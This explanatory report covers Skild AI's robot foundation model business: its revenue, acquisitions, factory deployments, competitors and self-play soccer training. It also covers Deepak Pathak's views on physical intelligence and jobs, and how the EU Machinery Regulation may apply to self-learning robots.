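In September 2026, ten months after its first commercial deployment, Skild AI announced annual run-rate revenue of $100 million, which is current sales of about $8 million a month projected over a full year. It had more than 60 paying customers, up from eight earlier in the year according to Popa.

Skild says its revenue grew from zero to about $30 million in a few months in 2025. The Next Web treats that as money earned in under six months, while SiliconANGLE calls it annualised. The annualised reading seems more likely, because counting back ten months from September 2026 puts the start of commercial deployments in November 2025, which would have left only a few weeks of that year to earn $30 million from them.

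Skild's software runs on hundreds of robots. If there are fewer than 1,000, a $100 million run rate is more than $100,000 per robot per year. That is a lot for software alone, so some of the revenue probably comes from installation, development work or hardware.

Skild bought the Fetch Robotics business from Zebra Technologies in April 2026. Fetch, which Melonee Wise founded in 2014, makes mobile robots for warehouses. Zebra bought it for $291 million in 2021 and announced in December 2025 that it was winding the division down, according to Oitzman's *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* (2026). Zebra received cash and a stake in Skild for the business, according to Evertiq's *Skild AI acquires Zebra’s robotics automation business* (2026), but the price is not public.

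Pathak told Oitzman that Skild made the purchase mainly for the Fetch team's experience deploying robots. It was unclear how many of the team's members remained after Zebra's announcement. Skild also got Symmetry, software that coordinates warehouse robots with human workers, and planned to keep selling Fetch robots. Fetch products account for only 4% of Skild's revenue, so the purchase explains little of the growth in sales, though it may explain more of the growth in customer numbers.

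Skild's best-documented industrial work is at NVIDIA's factory in Houston, where two-armed robots help assemble computer systems alongside the manufacturer Foxconn. In one procedure, a robot installs two parts and fastens 16 screws. Gupta told Crow that an earlier model needed three days of data to reach 95% accuracy there, while S1 reached 98.9% with three hours. That is much less data, but still far more than one video. The meaning of the 98.9% figure also depends on what he was counting. If it were the success rate for each screw, all 16 would go in correctly about 84% of the time.

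NVIDIA has invested in Skild, supplies it and buys from it, so its praise for S1 is not independent. Skild's other projects are at an earlier stage. It is working towards using S1 to make wire harnesses at Sumitomo Wiring Systems and is piloting kitchen robots with the Japanese trading company Mitsui.

Gupta expects S1 to be ready for customers to install in 2027. Skild had already described it as "at work with our commercial partners" in August 2026, which probably refers to tests and early projects like the one in Houston.

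Skild hopes that each deployment will improve the next one. The company concedes that a robot that already opens one kind of bottle learns little from opening thousands more. Skild plans to combine data from many specialised robots and train the general model on all of it, but it can use customers' data only where their contracts allow it.

### Learning soccer by self-play

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) argues that robot models trained on human data cannot exceed human ability, and proposes further reinforcement learning in which a model competes against itself.

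Skild tried this with soccer. In simulation, the model played against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Its only objective was to score goals. After the equivalent of 140 years of play, it had learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. Skild then transferred the policy to a humanoid robot, which played on a real pitch.

Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) explains that the model practised dribbling and kicking before it learned to play the game, with a separate reward and a human example for each drill. Google DeepMind had also used reinforcement learning to train small humanoids to play soccer, in work published in 2024. Skild's result extends that approach to a general robot model, but the company has not yet shown that self-play improves the factory or warehouse work its customers pay for.

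### Rivals

Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley, is probably Skild's closest competitor. It also makes AI for other companies' robots. In October 2026 it opened its latest models to outside developers, who can train them further on their own data. It was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, although it reportedly had no revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Skild's January valuation was about 140 times its September run rate, so investors in both companies are paying mainly for expected growth.

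Generalist AI is smaller. It raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. Its GEN-1.5 model, also announced in August 2026, learns from a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. According to Mossalgue, it averaged 59% on ten short, simple tasks, and 83% after brief further training on five minutes of data. These scores are not comparable with S1's 66% because the tasks are much shorter and Generalist's standard prompts include recorded movements and sensor data as well as images.

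SoftBank, which led Skild's latest funding round, is backing other robotics companies too. It agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, one of Skild's partners, for $5.4 billion. In November 2026 it led a $500 million investment in Agile Robots at a valuation of $8.5 billion, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation*.

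## What does Pathak say about general intelligence, jobs and safety?

Pathak thinks machines will reach general intelligence through physical interaction more than through language. He expects robots to take dangerous and unfilled jobs first and hopes work will eventually become optional. European law will soon affect how companies can sell such robots, though it is unclear how the rules apply to a model that learns from a video.

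### Physical interaction before language

At a Fortune conference in December 2025, Pathak showed a video of a Skild robot skipping down a pavement. "Apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything," he said, as Gordon reported in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). Climbing stairs or picking up a bottle is harder, because a person uses sight to "continuously correct" each movement. Pathak called this interaction "the root reason for human general intelligence" and said people don't appreciate it because almost everyone has it.

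Computer scientists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who noted in the late 1980s that computers could do well on intelligence tests yet fail at things young children can do. The usual explanation is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over far less time, so the older skills feel effortless.

A robot can also correct itself without sight. Pathak's four-legged RMA robot had no camera but often handled steps by adjusting to how its legs moved.

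He gave a longer version of the argument around August 2024, in TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs*. He argued that a language model could train on every physics textbook and still be unable to picture what happens when someone drops a ball. He blamed this gap for the models' tendency to make things up. Pathak wants AI to learn in the order that animals did, first sensing and moving, then using language. He calls the missing foundation "sensory motor common sense".

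Pathak still held this view in January 2026. In a Davos interview summarised by Heath (2026) in *Building one AI brain for every robot*, Pathak described physical intelligence as the real foundation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also doubted that Tesla's self-driving data would help its humanoid robot, Optimus, to generalise. This doubt fits his argument, since good driving involves avoiding contact with objects.

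In the NVIDIA AI Podcast episode *One Brain, Any Robot* (2026), one of Skild's founders, probably Pathak, said that the digital world is no more than 50 years old and that people were intelligent before it existed. This is a weak argument against language models, because people also had language long before computers.

### What language models have done since

Language-based models have improved greatly since 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 they were producing original mathematics and finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If physical skill were the foundation of all intelligence, these models, which have no bodies, should have stalled much earlier.

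Moravec's paradox also counts against Pathak's conclusion, because machines can evidently reason well without the physical skills that are hard for them. The route animals took to intelligence may be one of several.

His explanation for made-up answers is doubtful too. Language models have invented court cases and book titles, and it is hard to see how practice at handling objects would prevent that.

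Pathak could give a better reply by pointing to how newer models learn. In 2024 he said their recipe was "nothing else but data", but developers, including his own group, now also use reinforcement learning. Learning by doing seems to matter, as he has long argued, but models can learn this way in mathematics or code.

The dispute is partly about definitions. TheWrap describes AGI as AI with human-level thought and dexterity, so a model that cannot pour a glass of water does not qualify, even if it is very good at mathematics. Skild AI also included physical ability in the goal when it wrote in July 2025 that it was building towards "AGI for the real world". Pathak's claim is much harder to defend if general intelligence means reasoning alone.

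To help with the rest, researchers could train two models with the same computing power and give one of them a large share of robot data. If that model did better at tasks with no physical content, such as proving a theorem, the result would support Pathak's view. If it improved only at physical tasks, interaction would look more like a separate skill. Evidence that a language-based model could learn to control unfamiliar robots from very little robot data would also count against his view.

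Skild's comparison of video and written prompts doesn't settle this, because both models were trained on the same data. The comparison tested how best to describe a task to a robot.

### When he expects robots to arrive

Pathak is more definite about the order in which robots will spread than about the dates. On the NVIDIA podcast, the speaker who was probably Pathak said robots will eventually automate every action people take in the physical world, but he gave no year. He expected robots to start working around people in factories and warehouses during 2026, then in hospitals and hotels, and finally in homes, with each stage supplying data for the next. Skild already has robots working for paying customers, so the first stage has at least begun.

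Pathak thinks home robots are further off than many people in Silicon Valley do. According to TBPN Digest's *Skild AI raises $1.4B at $14B valuation* (2026), he said people who got one today would probably put it away within months, as they do with massage chairs. He expects people to get used to robots in shops and hospitals first.

The other founder on the podcast, evidently Gupta, said Skild's staff bet gelato on when home robots will arrive. Some expect them in two or three years, and others think that is too soon. When the host asked for a robot to fold laundry, one of the founders replied that the host could have one this year but might not want a machine that did only that.

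### Jobs and the shortage argument

At the Fortune event, Pathak appeared with Stephanie Zhan, a partner at Sequoia, which has invested in Skild. They answered fears about job losses with "Three S's": safety, shortages and social evolution (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*). Robots would take over work that endangers people's lives or health, fill vacancies in manual jobs and make drudgery optional.

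Pathak described "a good scenario" in which "work is more optional" and people do things they enjoy. Gordon writes that Pathak also admitted societies needed to figure out how to spread the gains, but reports no proposal for doing so. The good scenario depends on spreading them, because if robots do most paid work, the owners of robots and software collect much of what used to be wages, and work is optional only for people with another income.

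Business Today's *Desk jobs will be replaced by robots* (January 2026) attributes its headline's prediction to Pathak, but the words it quotes are "we see enterprise-like jobs getting filled by robots". He probably meant jobs in businesses rather than household chores, since Skild's robots work in places like factories and warehouses. He also said that there were "over a million unfilled jobs globally", that people do not want some jobs, and that Skild is focusing on these gaps.

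The shortage argument is reasonable for the first robots. If a warehouse can't fill ten of its 100 jobs, its owner can buy ten robots without anyone losing a job. But if the robots cost less than wages, the owner also has a reason to replace the other 90 workers. People might also take the vacant jobs if the pay or conditions were better, and robots reduce the pressure on the owner to improve either.

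Studies of earlier industrial robots have found different effects on employment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, but young people entering the workforce had fewer new factory jobs open to them.

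Robots therefore reduced factory jobs in both countries rather than just filling gaps, although in Germany they did not push existing workers out. The robots in these studies did narrow, repetitive work, so the results are an imperfect guide to general-purpose robots. The German result is also less reassuring than it looks, because Pathak expects hotels and hospitals to be among the next places to use robots.

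Skild's ambitions go beyond filling vacant jobs. According to Lichtenberg, Zhan said that companies like Skild aim to open up the market for all physical labour. If they succeed, labour shortages will account for only the early demand for robots.

Pathak told Business Today that no country dominates robot manufacturing yet. He called India "a strong contender" to become the next manufacturing hub after China.

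### Safety around people

Robots can spare people hazardous work, but they can also be dangerous. Conventional factory robots often work inside cages, and the podcast's speakers said the whole setup can cost several times as much as the robot. Pathak wants robots to work in open spaces alongside people, which makes them more useful but removes the simple protection of a cage.

On the podcast, one founder, apparently Gupta, described how Skild tests a robot before deployment. Staff first check that the robot can do its task. A robot that fits a part into a server, for example, has to place it correctly and quickly enough. They then change the conditions, perhaps by leaving a box in the way or turning off the lights. Finally, they check that the robot stays safe when something fails. If someone cuts the camera cable, safety guardrails should make the robot stop, or at least keep it within its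 permitted area.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. A two-legged robot falls over if it stops balancing, and the same speaker said homes are difficult partly because a robot could fall near a child.

These are risks of accidents. Neither Gordon's article nor the podcast's discussion of testing covers larger risks from very capable AI, such as systems that people can no longer control, so they don't show what Pathak thinks about those risks.

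### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must assess the risks of their machines and design them to remove or reduce those risks. The rules exclude machinery specially designed for military or police use.

Robots that learn are one of the Regulation's main additions, but its strictest new rule depends on what the learning system is for. Popa's claim that the Regulation was written mainly for models that, like S1, perform tasks absent from their training data is therefore too strong.

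Under European Union law, an outside body must assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" if they perform a safety function, which means protecting people from a risk, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone comes close. This rule does not cover software that cannot learn or evolve, according to the law's introductory notes. S1 would probably not need an outside assessment under this rule if it only decides how to pot a plant and conventional software handles stops and boundaries. It might need one if it also had to recognise and avoid people.

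A wider set of requirements covers the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy, even if the learned part performs no safety function. The machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs the safety functions, the system must also record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

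The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether these requirements cover S1. The model's weights stay fixed when it learns from a video, so one could argue that it hasn't evolved. But the introductory notes mention machines that can "learn to perform new actions", which S1 does after it reaches the customer.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that even a model that stopped learning before it went on sale counts as self-evolving, because its behaviour came from training. Intertek sells compliance services, so it has an interest in this broad reading. The reading would also make "self-evolving" nearly redundant, since the rule on outside assessment already specifies machine learning. The case for including S1 is stronger, because a customer can give it a new task after installation. S1 probably falls within the wider requirements, but a regulator or court could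 decide otherwise.

If it does, the limit to a defined task could be awkward for a company that promises "any robot, any task, one brain". The manufacturer would have to decide in advance which kinds of task the robot may learn. A customer who taught it other kinds might take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the Regulation, this can happen if someone makes an unforeseen change, including a digital one, that creates a new hazard and calls for significant new protection. It is uncertain whether showing a robot a video would count.

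The EU published amendments to its AI Act on 24 July 2026, and KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the European Commission still has to write the new requirements, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

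The Commission released four chapters of its official guide in autumn 2026, but the drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so robot makers may have to settle some of these questions with assessors or in court.
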